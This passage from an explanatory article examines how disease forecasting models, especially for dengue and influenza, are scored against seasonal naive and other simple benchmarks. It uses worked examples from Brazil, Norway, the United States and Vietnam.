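Anyone can check this, because Panja and colleagues have published their data and code. The long influenza, chickenpox and dengue series would be best for this. The test should give each pretrained model at least two or three years of history, move the forecast origin through several whole seasons, and include the last-value forecast, the seasonal naive forecast and a seasonal average as benchmarks. These series have been public for years, so the result would be convincing only for models whose training data are known to exclude them.

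## When last year is a poor guide

A seasonal naive forecast repeats last year's counts, so it treats the effects of that year's weather, circulating strains, school closures and reporting faults as part of the normal seasonal pattern. After an unusual year, its errors can be so large that even a weak model easily beats it.

Suppose a lockdown had held last year's counts in the invented series to 12, 15, 20 and 22, and this year's epidemic and the trained model's forecasts stayed the same.

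| Weeks after the origin | Last year's count (the forecast) | This year's count | Seasonal naive error | Last-value error | Trained model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 150 | 138 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 230 | 215 | 120 | 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 340 | 320 | 230 | 50 |
| 4 | 22 | 400 | 378 | 290 | 60 |
| MAE | | | 262.75 | 170 | 36.25 |

The seasonal naive forecast's MAE rises from 62.5 to 262.75. The last-value forecast, which involves no training, now appears 35% better than the seasonal naive forecast. The trained model's relative error falls from 0.58 to 0.14, although its forecasts are only as accurate as before.

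One abnormal year affects two seasons of results. In the abnormal year, the seasonal naive forecast repeats the counts from an ordinary year and is inaccurate, but so are most models. A year later it repeats the abnormal counts and is inaccurate again, while a model trained on many years may be accurate again. Models beat the seasonal naive forecast most easily in this second season.

### Influenza and RSV after the lockdowns

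Measures against COVID-19 also nearly stopped influenza and RSV in many countries in the winter of 2020–21, and both viruses later returned out of season. *Forecastability of infectious disease time series* (White and León, 2026) notes that influenza rose unusually in the United States in the spring of 2022. A seasonal naive forecast would have predicted another spring wave in 2023.

Norwegian hospital data show how large such errors can be. *The accuracy of forecasted hospital admission for respiratory tract infections in children* (Methi and Magnusson, 2025) reports monthly admissions among children aged 0–5. Before the pandemic, admissions peaked every January. They fell sharply from early 2020, then reached 1,810 in November 2021, mostly because of RSV. The next winter was close to normal. The table compares that winter's admissions with the previous year's counts and with Methi and Magnusson's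 projection from the 2017–2019 pattern.

| Month | Previous year's count | Projection from 2017–2019 | Observed, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 1,273 | 377 | 585 |
| November | 1,810 | 451 | 720 |
| December | 705 | 588 | 1,163 |
| January | 359 | 900 | 988 |
| MAE, August to May | 348 | 186 | |

Forecasts based on pre-pandemic averages, which were at least three years old, had little more than half the error of forecasts that repeated last year's counts. A machine-learning model with a relative error of 0.53 against the seasonal naive forecast would therefore have done no better than those averages. Repeating the previous month's count gave a mean absolute error of 166 for forecasts one month ahead.

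Methi and Magnusson also tried to model the rebound by assuming that the children who had escaped infection during the lockdown would fall ill the following season, in addition to the usual number. This gave a peak of 1,763 admissions, close to the actual 1,810, but in January instead of November, so a hospital that hired extra staff for January would have missed the surge. Over the whole period from August 2021 to May 2023, the scenario's MAE was 346, against 276 for the plain 2017–2019 pattern. They still judged it the most accurate of their four scenarios, partly because they also used a measure that allows for errors in timing.

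### Brazil's record dengue year

Brazil had 6,484,890 probable dengue cases in 2024 (Laboissière, 2025, *Dengue cases in Brazil surpass 6.4M in 2024*). Freitas, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases*, calculate that the 2023–24 season was more than three times as large as the next largest. They attribute its size to dengue's spread into new areas and probably to El Niño's effects on temperature and rainfall.

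Ministério da Saúde's November 2025 slides, *Panorama epidemiológico e Ações de preparação para sazonalidade 2025/2026 de arboviroses*, put the count for the first 47 weeks of 2025 at 1,636,599. That was 75% below the same weeks of 2024 but still above the range the ministry considers usual, so anyone comparing 2025 only with 2024 would have wrongly concluded that it was a quiet year.

Freitas and colleagues forecast cases in Brazil's 118 health districts from case history alone. Their model combines a typical level for each district, a smooth curve for the week of the year and a random effect for each season. The next season's random effect is unknown, so the median forecast is close to an average seasonal curve. Freitas and colleagues suggest that other groups use the model as a baseline. The table compares its national median with the previous season's total.

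| Season | Observed cases | Previous season's total | Median forecast from case history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 6.45 million | 1.44 million | 1.07 million |
| 2024–25 | About 1.6 million | 6.45 million | 1.53 million |

The last observed figure is the ministry's count for weeks 1 to 47 of 2025. Brazilian dengue seasons run from week 41 to week 40 of the next year, so this count does not match the season exactly, but it is close enough to show the pattern. In the record season, the seasonal naive forecast, which copies the previous total, missed by 5.0 million cases and the model missed by 5.4 million. A season later, the naive forecast missed by 4.8 million and the model by roughly 0.1 million. Pooled over both seasons, the model's error was about 0.56 times the naive forecast's, but the ratio was about 1.1 in the first season and 0.02 in the second.

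The Federal District is the most extreme case. Its dengue incidence in 2024 was about 10,400 cases per 100,000 people, and probable cases fell by 96% in 2025, according to Correio da Manhã's *DF registrou redução de 96% nos casos prováveis de dengue* (2026). That implies an incidence of roughly 420 in 2025, and an ensemble forecast published in 2024 was about twice that, at 880. Yet most papers would count this as a very good result, because the forecast's error is only about 0.05 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the 2024 figure.

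### The Infodengue–Mosqlimate challenge

The forecast for the Federal District came from a challenge that Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute, launched in June 2024 through its early-warning system, Infodengue. According to *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control*, the paper on the results, six international teams received case and climate data and forecast the 2024 and 2025 seasons in five states, which gave ten test targets. The teams used Mosqlimate, an open platform for dengue data and models.

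Mosqlimate's *Dengue Forecast Ensemble*, the project's code repository, gives the rules in more detail, though it lists seven teams and names 2022–23 and 2023–24 as the test seasons and 2024–25 as the season to forecast. For each season, the training data ended in week 25, in June, and the forecast ran from week 41 to week 40 of the following year. Teams had to cover at least Amazonas, Ceará, Goiás, Minas Gerais and Paraná, one state from each region. They submitted weekly counts and a season total, each with a 90% range.

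The forecast horizons ran from 16 to 67 weeks, much longer than in the influenza and COVID-19 hubs. For the 2024–25 season, a seasonal naive forecast made in week 25 of 2024 would copy the record epidemic for all targets up to week 25 of 2025, including those around the usual April peak. For later targets, it would copy the middle of 2023.

The organisers' slides, *Forecasting Arbovirus Diseases* (Coelho, 2024), list the scores: the continuous ranked probability score (which compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome), the logarithmic score, the interval score, and errors around the start and peak of the epidemic. None of these compares a model with a simple forecast. The models in the repository include neural networks and Bayesian models, but no seasonal naive or last-value forecast. The published descriptions therefore support a ranking of the models but don't show how much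 better they were than a copy of last year's counts.

Results varied between years and states, and no model was consistently best, particularly in the atypical year of 2024. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks* reports that the centre's model, which uses temperature, rainfall and drought indicators, was among the best in the record epidemic. Climate data could well help in a year like 2024, when climate was part of the cause, but the report is a participant's account of its own model in a single extreme season.

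The abnormal year also affected the models. Coelho's slides show two versions of the organisers' ensemble, one trained to combine the models under conditions like those of 2023 and the other under conditions like those of 2024. The table gives their median forecasts for the 2024–25 season, in cases per 100,000 people.

| State | Incidence in 2024 | Ensemble, 2023 conditions | Ensemble, 2024 conditions |
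|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | 4,726 | 1,646 | 5,421 |
| Minas Gerais | 8,552 | 1,519 | 6,478 |
| Paraná | 5,872 | 5,111 | 17,374 |
| Federal District | 10,400 | 877 | 892 |

The choice of training year changed the forecast more than threefold in three of these states. Fiocruz's *Forecast of dengue cases in 2025* describes an October 2024 webinar where experts said that the models did not predict another epidemic as large as 2024's, though the south might have a larger one. The national forecast was right, but any forecast of a return to the usual level would also have been right.

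The second edition tested its models on three seasons and ranked them separately in each. The organisers combined the five best models from 2022–23 and 2023–24 and tested the combination on 2024–25. *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025* (Coelho, 2025) reports that the combination was 12% more accurate on average than the best single model. Choosing the models on earlier seasons makes this result more convincing, but the comparison is still only between models.

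The challenge forecast 1.8 million cases for 2025–26, according to Coelho's slides for the health ministry. That is close to the 2025 count, so the national forecast could hardly be much more accurate than repeating that count. Comparing the forecast with the outcome would test the models' skill far better than the season after the record did.

### Cycles, trends and changes in reporting

Some diseases alternate between large and small years for biological reasons. Suppose a disease's yearly peak alternates regularly between 400 and 100 cases. The seasonal naive forecast misses the peak by 300 every year, while a constant forecast of the average, 250, misses by 150. A model can beat both just by learning that the years alternate. Copying the count from two years earlier (m = 104) would be a fairer benchmark, but it needs two years of history before the first forecast instead of one.

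Dengue's cycles are too irregular for any fixed seasonal period m. Infection with one of the four serotypes does not give lasting protection against the others. Ministério da Saúde's *Nota Informativa nº 12/2025* (2025) explains that serotype 3 was important in Brazil between 2004 and 2008 and then largely disappeared, leaving many people susceptible to it. By late March 2025, Ministério da Saúde attributed 22% of Brazil's cases to this serotype. Codeço (2025), in *Infodengue para vigilância de arboviroses no Brasil e a iniciativa Infodengue-Mosqlimate*, lists the arrival of serotypes among the large-scale causes of epidemics, along with climate anomalies and the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecast that repeats last year's count cannot account for a serotype that arrived after that count was made.

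When cases follow a steady trend, the seasonal naive forecast is always one year behind. If cases grow by 30% a year, it is 23% too low every year, and any model that recognises growth will beat it. In southern Brazil, for example, Freitas and colleagues found exceptionally high dengue counts in all three states in both 2022–23 and 2023–24, as the disease spread into places with little earlier transmission. Their model was less accurate there because it relied on data from years when dengue was rare.

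Changes in testing or reporting can produce a false trend. White and León cut their 2023–24 data short because US hospitals' reporting of COVID-19 and influenza admissions became voluntary after 30 April 2024. Reporting requirements changed from daily to weekly that November. If some hospitals stopped reporting in between, a seasonal naive forecast for the summer of 2025 would copy counts that were too low, and a model that followed recent weeks would beat it without predicting anything about the disease. White and León also note that wider use of tests for several viruses at once may detect more influenza. Where available, a proportion such as influenza's share of emergency visits is less sensitive to the number of hospitals reporting, though more testing can still raise it.

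### Outbreaks with no previous year

A new disease has no data from the previous year for the seasonal naive forecast to copy. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) built the *IDOBE* benchmark for this situation from 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases, with data going back to 1910. They smoothed each weekly series, cut it at the low points between waves, and kept waves that lasted 8 to 52 weeks. Eleven models then forecast one to four weeks ahead as each outbreak unfolded.

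The two classical models, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, could learn only from the outbreak in progress, while the neural networks trained on other outbreaks. Adiga and colleagues divided the weighted interval score (WIS) by the observed count, so weeks with few cases strongly influence the average.

| Model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Exponential smoothing | 4.1 | 7.4 |
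| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Exponential smoothing did best before the peak, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer did best after it. Data from other outbreaks seems to help most at longer horizons, when a model has to predict that a rise will end.

The random split of outbreaks into training and test sets makes this result less certain. Adiga and colleagues added four weeks to both ends of every outbreak, so two consecutive waves in one state can share eight weeks. If one wave is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the network has trained on some of the counts it must forecast. The same COVID-19 wave in a neighbouring state may also be in the training set. A split by date would remove both problems.

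A seasonal naive forecast does not suit this benchmark, because the task treats every outbreak as new. A last-value forecast, which repeats the latest count, would suit it well but is not among the 11 models. Readers can see that some neural networks beat ARIMA, but not whether they beat the last-value forecast, which outperformed most neural networks in SpatialEpiBench.

### Some seasons are harder to forecast than others

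White and León asked whether some series are harder to forecast whatever the model. They used a measure called forecastability, which treats a series as a mixture of waves of different frequencies:

Ω = 1 − H / log(2π), where H = −∫ f(ω) log f(ω) dω

Here f(ω) is the share of the series' variance at frequency ω, and the integral runs from −π to π. Ω ranges from 0 for pure noise, whose variance is spread evenly over all frequencies, to 1, or 100%, for a perfect wave, whose variance is all at one frequency. It is about 1% for daily stock returns and can exceed 50% for monthly temperatures.

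For influenza hospital admissions in California, forecastability ranged from 19.5% in 2021–22 to 41.6% in 2017–18. Seasons with higher peaks were more forecastable, and peak size explained 81% of the variation between seasons. The two seasons around the 2009 influenza pandemic were less forecastable than expected for their size.

White and León then compared forecastability with the accuracy of the COVID-19 and influenza hubs' ensembles in 2022–23 and 2023–24. In both seasons and for both diseases, the ensemble's advantage over the last-value reference was larger in places with higher forecastability. Relative WIS fell by 0.005 to 0.012 for each extra percentage point of forecastability. For COVID-19 in 2022–23, forecastability ranged from 10% in Idaho to 30% for the whole country, a gap that corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 in relative WIS. The same method can therefore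 score quite differently against the same reference in two places, and perhaps in two seasons.

The reference behaved less consistently. Its WIS had no steady relationship with forecastability, but its MAE improved significantly with forecastability in three of the four cases. For the influenza ensemble in 2022–23, neither measure was significantly related to forecastability. White and León suggest this may reflect irregular influenza after the pandemic and the switch to a new forecasting target.

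The measure has limits as a correction for difficult seasons. White and León calculated it from each complete season, so a forecaster could not have known it in advance. It is also sensitive to how the data are prepared. It was clearly linked with population size in daily data, but in weekly data the link remained significant in only one of four cases.

Forecastability is also a weak indicator of how well a seasonal naive forecast will do, because it describes the shape of one season, while the forecast's accuracy depends on how similar two seasons are. California's 2017–18 season had the highest forecastability and also the highest peak in the data, so a copy of the previous year would have been too low at the peak. A smooth, sharp epidemic can be easy to forecast from recent weeks even when it is hard to forecast from last year's counts.

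### When the season is very regular

The opposite situation is a season that closely resembles the last one. Suppose last year's counts in the invented series had been 135, 200, 295 and 350. The seasonal naive forecast's MAE would be 35, and the trained model's 36.25 would give it a relative error of 1.04, compared with 0.14 after the lockdown year. The model's MAE would be only 1.25 cases higher, in weeks that average 280 cases.

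A good model can also lose to the seasonal naive forecast by chance. Suppose each season's size is the usual size plus an independent random deviation, normally distributed around zero, and that a model predicts exactly the usual size. No forecast made before the season could have a lower expected error. Last year's count is still closer whenever last year's deviation lies between zero and twice this year's. This happens with probability arctan(2)/π, so even this ideal long-range forecast would lose in about 35% of seasons.

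Doing slightly worse than the seasonal naive forecast in a single season is therefore weak evidence against a model. Doing worse over several seasons is more serious, and so is doing worse on forecasts one or two weeks ahead, because the model can use this year's counts while the seasonal naive forecast uses only last year's.

### Remedies and what they cost

The invented series with the lockdown year shows how much each remedy changes the result. Suppose the counts were 120, 180, 260 and 310 three years ago and, as before, 160, 240, 330 and 390 two years ago.

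| Reference | MAE | Trained model's relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive, copying the lockdown year | 262.75 | 0.14 |
| Last-value | 170 | 0.21 |
| Mean of three years | 108 | 0.33 |
| Median of three years | 62.5 | 0.58 |
| Latest normal year | 10 | 3.6 |

Replacing the abnormal year with the latest normal one gives the hardest test here, though mainly because the epidemic two years ago happened to resemble this year's. The replacement is also older, so it misses more of any trend or change in reporting, and using it requires a definition of "normal". Gouveia's *Diagram illustrating the MEM method applied to the HMR RRAS 12* illustrates a numerical rule, which sets dengue thresholds for part of São Paulo state using only seasons between the 10th and 90th percentiles. This rule is easy to state and check, but in a record of ten seasons it drops the largest and smallest even if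 nothing unusual happened in them.

Averaging spreads an abnormal year's effect over a longer period. If one year departs from the usual level by δ, the seasonal naive forecast is wrong by δ in that year and again in the next. A five-year mean is wrong by δ in that year and by δ/5 in each of the following five, so the total error is the same. Dengue in the Americas is an example of this longer-lasting effect. The figures below follow from the percentage changes in ReliefWeb's *Dengue Epidemiological Situation in the Region of the Americas* (2025) and PAHO's *Dengue Epidemiological Situation in the Region of the Americas* (2026).

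| Period | Suspected cases | Same period a year earlier | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, to week 26 | 3.3 million | 11.1 million | 3.8 million |
| 2026, to week 42 | 2.0 million | 4.2 million | 4.9 million |

In 2025 the average was far better than the previous year's count. In 2026 it was worse, because it still included 2024.

A single abnormal year does not distort a median of three or more years, so the median is the best default for a stable disease with enough history. It fails when two abnormal years are both too high or both too low. In Norway, a normal January had about 900 admissions, the lockdown pattern implied about 200, and January 2022 had 359. The median of those three is 359, but January 2023 had 988. A median also lags behind a trend. With growth of 30% a year, a five-year median is 54% too low, compared with 23% for last year's count.

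Requiring a model to beat the last-value forecast as well as the seasonal naive forecast protects against an abnormal year at short horizons, because the latest count reflects the current season. It adds little protection at long horizons. In the Brazilian challenge, the last-value forecast would have repeated a June count, taken after the peak, for a whole season that began in October. For forecasts that far ahead, a seasonal median is the better second benchmark.

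Reporting each season separately is the only remedy that leaves the seasonal naive benchmark unchanged. Readers can then see, for example, if a model halved the benchmark's error only in the season after a lockdown. The separate figures are noisier than a single overall figure, and the approach works only if the test covers several seasons.

### Excluding a year without steering the result

Anyone who excludes a year after seeing the data can choose the exclusion that suits them. This is a real concern here, because the trained model's relative error in the table ranges from 0.14 to 3.6 depending on how a single year is treated. But keeping the abnormal year is also a choice, and in this case it is the one that favours the model most.

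Removing an atypical year from the reference's history usually makes the reference harder for the model to beat, and every forecast is still scored. Removing the year from the test period is riskier, because the researcher may drop the season in which the model failed. It also removes evidence that health departments need, since they most want a forecast when the season is unusual. *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control*, a study of Vietnam's Mekong Delta, reports that recent disruptions to the seasonal pattern made its models' forecasts less accurate. A test limited to typical years would not have shown this.

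A few rules make it harder to bias the comparison through the choice of which years count as abnormal. The researcher can define an abnormal year by a documented cause, such as a lockdown or a change in case definition, or by a numerical threshold, and fix the definition before scoring any model. The rule should use only data available at each forecast origin. For example, a forecaster in the autumn of 2021 knew that the previous winter had been abnormal and could have avoided copying its counts. The model's developer should be free to drop the same year from the training data, so that neither the benchmark nor the model has an advantage.

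The researcher should then publish the relative error with and without the excluded year. Readers can see whether the conclusion depends on that year and, if it does, judge whether the stated reason for excluding it is good enough.

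## Judging whether a lower error is useful

A model can beat the seasonal naive forecast in a fair test over several seasons and still not help a health department. Departments plan around the start and peak of an epidemic, and an average error over all weeks only indirectly measures how well a model forecasts these. The invented figures below are MAEs for a year with 40 quiet weeks and 12 epidemic weeks.

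| | Quiet weeks | Epidemic weeks | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 15 | 60 | 25.4 |
| Model | 3 | 80 | 20.8 |

The model's relative error is 0.82 over the year but 1.33 during the epidemic. Its lower error over the year comes from following recent counts in summer, when few people need a forecast. Weeks with few cases have even more influence on log-scale scores and percentage errors.

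A model can make a large and real improvement on the baseline and still underpredict the peaks. In *Climate variation and serotype competition drive dengue outbreak dynamics in Singapore*, Finch, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared a seasonal baseline with a model that used climate and serotype data, over 2009–2022. The model's score for whole forecast distributions was 60% better than the baseline's when it had data up to the target week, and 32% better when it forecast eight weeks ahead. It still underpredicted the large peaks of 2020 and 2022.

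### Why smooth forecasts score well

Training on squared error teaches a model to understate peaks that it cannot time. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) sets out the argument for weather models, and it applies equally to case counts. Let the true departure from the usual level have a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecast departure have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ with the truth. The mean squared error is then

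1 + s² − 2ρs

Let ρ be the correlation between a forecast's departures from the seasonal pattern and the real departures, and let s be the size of the forecast's departures relative to the real ones. Mean squared error is smallest when s = ρ. If ρ is 0.6, the best-scoring forecast has departures only 60% as large as the real ones, and its mean squared error is 0.64 times the variance of the real departures. A forecast with the same correlation and departures of realistic size has an error of 0.80 times that variance.

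When nobody can time the peak, a smooth forecast is the best single guess. But a health department that reads the forecast's highest point as the likely height of the peak will prepare for too small an epidemic.

### The double penalty for a shifted peak

Suppose last year's epidemic had the same shape as this year's but came two weeks later. The seasonal naive forecast repeats last year's counts, so it predicts this year's epidemic two weeks late. A model instead forecasts 100 cases every week.

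| Week | Observed | Seasonal naive | Flat model | Seasonal naive error | Flat model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 4 | 250 | 40 | 100 | 210 | 150 |
| 5 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| 6 | 250 | 250 | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| 7 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| 8 | 40 | 250 | 100 | 210 | 60 |
| 9 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
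| 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| MAE | | | | 122 | 96 |

The flat model has a relative error of 0.79, although it predicts no epidemic. The seasonal naive forecast is 610 cases too low over weeks 2 to 5, when it misses the real peak, and 610 too high over weeks 7 to 10, when it predicts a false one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. RMSE also favors the flat model, at 127 compared with 168 for the seasonal naive forecast. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) reports the same problem with household electricity use, where a flat forecast can beat one that places a peak of the right size half an hour early.

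The double penalty makes the seasonal naive forecast easier to beat, because the forecast repeats last year's sharp peak and epidemics rarely peak in the same week two years in a row. Part of a model's advantage may therefore come only from its forecasts being smoother. Researchers can check this by smoothing the seasonal naive forecast too, which requires no training. If last year's counts were 20 in the weeks just before and after those in the table, a five-week moving average of last year's curve has an MAE of 102, 17% lower than without smoothing.

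### Peak timing and height

One remedy is to score the peak directly. *Optimal multi-source forecasting of seasonal influenza* uses two measures:

Peak week error = |observed peak week − forecast peak week|

Peak magnitude error = |observed height − forecast height| ÷ observed height

In the example, the seasonal naive forecast has a peak week error of two weeks and a magnitude error of zero. The flat model has no peak week, and its magnitude error is 75%. A hospital planning how many beds to have ready would do far better with the seasonal naive forecast.

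The seasonal naive reference for these measures is the week and height of last year's peak. A reference built from several years should use the median peak week and the median peak height, because the peak of the average curve is too low.

A model's average error is often a poor guide to how well it predicts the peak. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (2026), several models had a competitive RMSE on simulated epidemics but got the peak wrong. Models that overestimated growth predicted peaks too early, and overly damped ones too late. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports that Australia's forecasts tended to be too low two to four weeks before a peak and too high from a week before it to a week after.

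If a researcher averages signed errors in the predicted peak week, a forecast two weeks early and another two weeks late cancel out, so a study should also report the average absolute error. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (Tabataba et al., 2017) leaves out forecasts made after the peak, when the peak week is easy to identify. Peaks are also scarce, since three seasons in ten regions contain only 30.

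Dynamic time warping penalizes timing errors less. It stretches or compresses the time axis to line up two curves as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. In the example, the total is 40 for the seasonal naive forecast and 960 for the flat line. But the measure ignores when changes happen, as *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (2021) points out, so it would barely penalize a forecast that put the epidemic in the wrong month.

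### Scores during growth

Forecasts matter most while cases are rising, which is when many models do worst, as in SpatialEpiBench. For US COVID-19 cases, the hub's ensemble beat the last-value reference on average, but Lopez and colleagues found that its 95% ranges contained the reported count less than half the time in November 2020, as the winter wave began, even for forecasts made one week ahead. After similar failures in later waves, CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. The hub's teams predicted increases most often for weeks that turned out to be the peak.

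Lopez and colleagues sorted weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases by the estimated reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. This helps diagnose a model's errors, but a future week's phase depends on the outcome, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that weighting scores by the outcome rewards exaggerated forecasts. CDC's older influenza challenges had a mild version of this problem. According to *Multiscale Influenza Forecasting* (2019), scoring of regional and national short-term forecasts began four weeks before the observed start of the season, so a false alarm well before that did not affect the score.

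A safer growth score uses only forecasts made after, say, three consecutive weekly rises. Its seasonal reference is last year's growth over the same weeks. In the invented series from earlier sections, the count rose over two weeks from 120 to 260 last year, a factor of 2.2, and from 150 to 340 this year, a factor of 2.3.

Another option is to keep every week but ignore differences below a chosen level. If the level is 200 cases, the researcher raises every lower forecast and observation to 200, then calculates MAE as usual. Weeks with fewer than 200 cases then add no error unless the forecast is above 200. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops scores of this kind. They do not remove the double penalty, however. In the example, the flat model's MAE at this level is 30 and the seasonal naive forecast's is 50.

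### Crossing an outbreak threshold

Many decisions depend on whether cases will exceed a threshold. Each forecast is then a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct "no". The hit rate is the share of exceedances that the forecast predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-exceedances that it wrongly predicted as exceedances.

In *Evaluating probabilistic dengue risk forecasts from a prototype early warning system*, Lowe, Coelho and colleagues (2016) tested dengue forecasts their team had issued three months before the 2014 World Cup in Brazil. They compared the forecasts with the average June incidence of 2000–2013 in each of 553 areas. They classed an area as high risk if its June dengue rate was equivalent to more than 300 cases per 100,000 people a year.

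| | Model | Seasonal mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 81 | 46 |
| Misses | 60 | 95 |
| False alarms | 94 | 55 |
| Correct "no" | 318 | 357 |
| Hit rate | 57% | 33% |
| False alarm rate | 23% | 13% |
| Areas classified correctly | 399 | 403 |

The model was correct slightly less often than the seasonal mean, but it identified 35 more of the areas that went on to have high risk. Whether that is worth 39 extra false alarms depends on the cost of a control campaign and the loss it prevents. Suppose a campaign costs one unit and prevents a loss of L units in a high-risk area. Campaign costs and remaining losses would total 175 + 60L using the model and 101 + 95L using the seasonal mean, so the model would be cheaper if L is above 2.1.

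*Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* turns such costs into a score called relative value:

V = (cost without a forecast − cost with it) ÷ (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect one)

Without a forecast, the cost is that of always acting or never acting, whichever is lower. With L = 3 in the Brazilian example, never acting costs 423, following the model costs 355, following the seasonal mean costs 386, and following a perfect forecast costs 141. The relative value is 0.24 for the model and 0.13 for the seasonal mean. With L = 2, never acting is cheaper than following either the model or the seasonal mean.

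The model had one advantage in this comparison. It issued a high-risk warning when the probability of high risk exceeded 18%, while the seasonal benchmark issued one only when the seasonal mean exceeded the high-risk threshold. A fairer seasonal benchmark would use the share of past Junes in which an area exceeded the threshold, and warn at a similarly low probability. It would have had more hits and more false alarms than the seasonal mean did. The seasonal bands that Freitas and colleagues calculate from case history could serve the same purpose.

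Departments that divide a fixed stock between regions need another measure. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and Rogers, 2023) scored COVID-19 hospital forecasts by how much need would go unmet if officials used them to allocate resources, and the ranking differed substantially from the WIS ranking. Suppose two regions will need 50 and 350 beds, and 320 are available. A forecast of 100 and 300 misses by 50 in each region. Dividing the beds in proportion to it leaves 30 empty in the first region and 110 patients without a bed in the second. A forecast of 25 and 175 misses by 100 on average, but its proportions are right, so only 80 patients go without, the fewest possible.

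### D-MOSS, Vietnam's operational dengue system

*Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* applied most of these measures to forecasts for all 63 provinces from July 2019 to September 2022, made one to six months ahead. D-MOSS combines several dengue models that use recent cases, satellite data and 42 runs of a seasonal climate forecast, and its operators refit it every month. The table compares D-MOSS with the running same-month average, with RMSE in cases per 100,000 people.

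| Months ahead | D-MOSS RMSE | Seasonal average RMSE | Relative error | D-MOSS peak error (months) | Seasonal average peak error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 23.9 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 26.0 | 28.3 | 0.92 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 28.0 | 32.6 | 0.86 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 33.1 | 0.86 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 25.4 | 34.4 | 0.74 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 26.0 | 35.4 | 0.73 | 3.1 | 5.8 |

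Over all horizons, D-MOSS had an RMSE 18% lower than the seasonal average and 37% lower than the random draws. On dynamic time warping, D-MOSS and the seasonal average tied overall, but D-MOSS was worse at two to four months. The evaluators conclude that D-MOSS added most at four to six months, which they credit to the climate forecasts.

The seasonal average's errors cast doubt on that conclusion. A same-month average should be about equally accurate at every horizon, but here its RMSE rises by 48%. The random reference's RMSE falls by 5%, so the test months did not become harder to forecast. At six months, the seasonal average's error in placing the peak is 5.8 months, against 5.0 for the random reference. A misalignment that grows with the horizon could produce this pattern.

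If the seasonal average's true RMSE is about 23.9 at every horizon, D-MOSS beats it one month ahead, but its RMSE is 6% to 19% larger at two to six months. That would fit an earlier retrospective test, in which D-MOSS beat a seasonal baseline only at one to three months and had a 12.5% larger error at six months. The one-month gain is the most reliable result, and project workshops suggest that officials use D-MOSS mostly for the coming month.

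The largest errors came in June, mainly because an early outbreak produced 63,220 cases in June 2022. Incidence peaked that month in 31 provinces, and D-MOSS correctly forecast this a month ahead in one of them. The evaluators point to immunity that had waned during COVID-19 restrictions and to changes in the dominant serotype, neither of which the system includes. A seasonal average would also have missed the June peaks, because most provinces usually peak in September or October.

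The evaluators then tested four decisions they had developed with Vietnamese officials, using forecasts issued in April and May 2020 for June to October. For the main results, they defined an outbreak as a count more than two standard deviations above the usual level. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a rule that always answers "no".

| Decision | Cases tested | Answer was "yes" | Accuracy of always "no" |
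|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting: will this be an above-average year? | 63 | 8 | 0.87 |
| Wet spring: will this weather bring an outbreak? | 285 | 18 | 0.94 |
| Early warning: will rising cases become an outbreak? | 50 | 9 | 0.82 |
| Outbreak management: which month will be the peak? | 40 | 8 | 0.80 |

The accuracy of D-MOSS peaked at 0.83 to 0.94 across the four decisions, almost exactly the accuracy of always answering "no". The peaks came at high probability cut-offs, where the system rarely issued a warning, and the evaluators attribute this to the small number of outbreaks. At a cut-off of 50%, accuracy was only 0.53 to 0.78, but D-MOSS caught 63% to 78% of the exceedances, whereas always answering "no" catches none. Between 17% and 41% of the alarms from D-MOSS were correct.

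The D-MOSS probabilities were too high. The April forecasts had Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.38. This score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Giving every case the overall share of "yes" answers would have scored between 0.06 and 0.16, though nobody knew that share in advance. D-MOSS was better at ranking. For the wet-spring and early-warning decisions, it gave a random exceedance a higher probability than a random non-exceedance more than 80% of the time, so a department could use the ranking to decide which provinces to inspect first. The evaluation does not show whether a seasonal reference would have ranked them as well. Because 2020 was a fairly typical year, it also does not show how useful the forecasts would be for these decisions in a large epidemic.

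### What officials already use

Under a 2016 government decision, Vietnamese officials declare an outbreak in a commune when cases exceed the average for the same period over the past three years. The health ministry also uses a five-year version that leaves out outbreak years. D-MOSS would replace these averages, so comparing it with them is the fairest test of whether officials should switch. Lowe and colleagues similarly argue that a useful forecast supports a different action from the one the department would have taken anyway.

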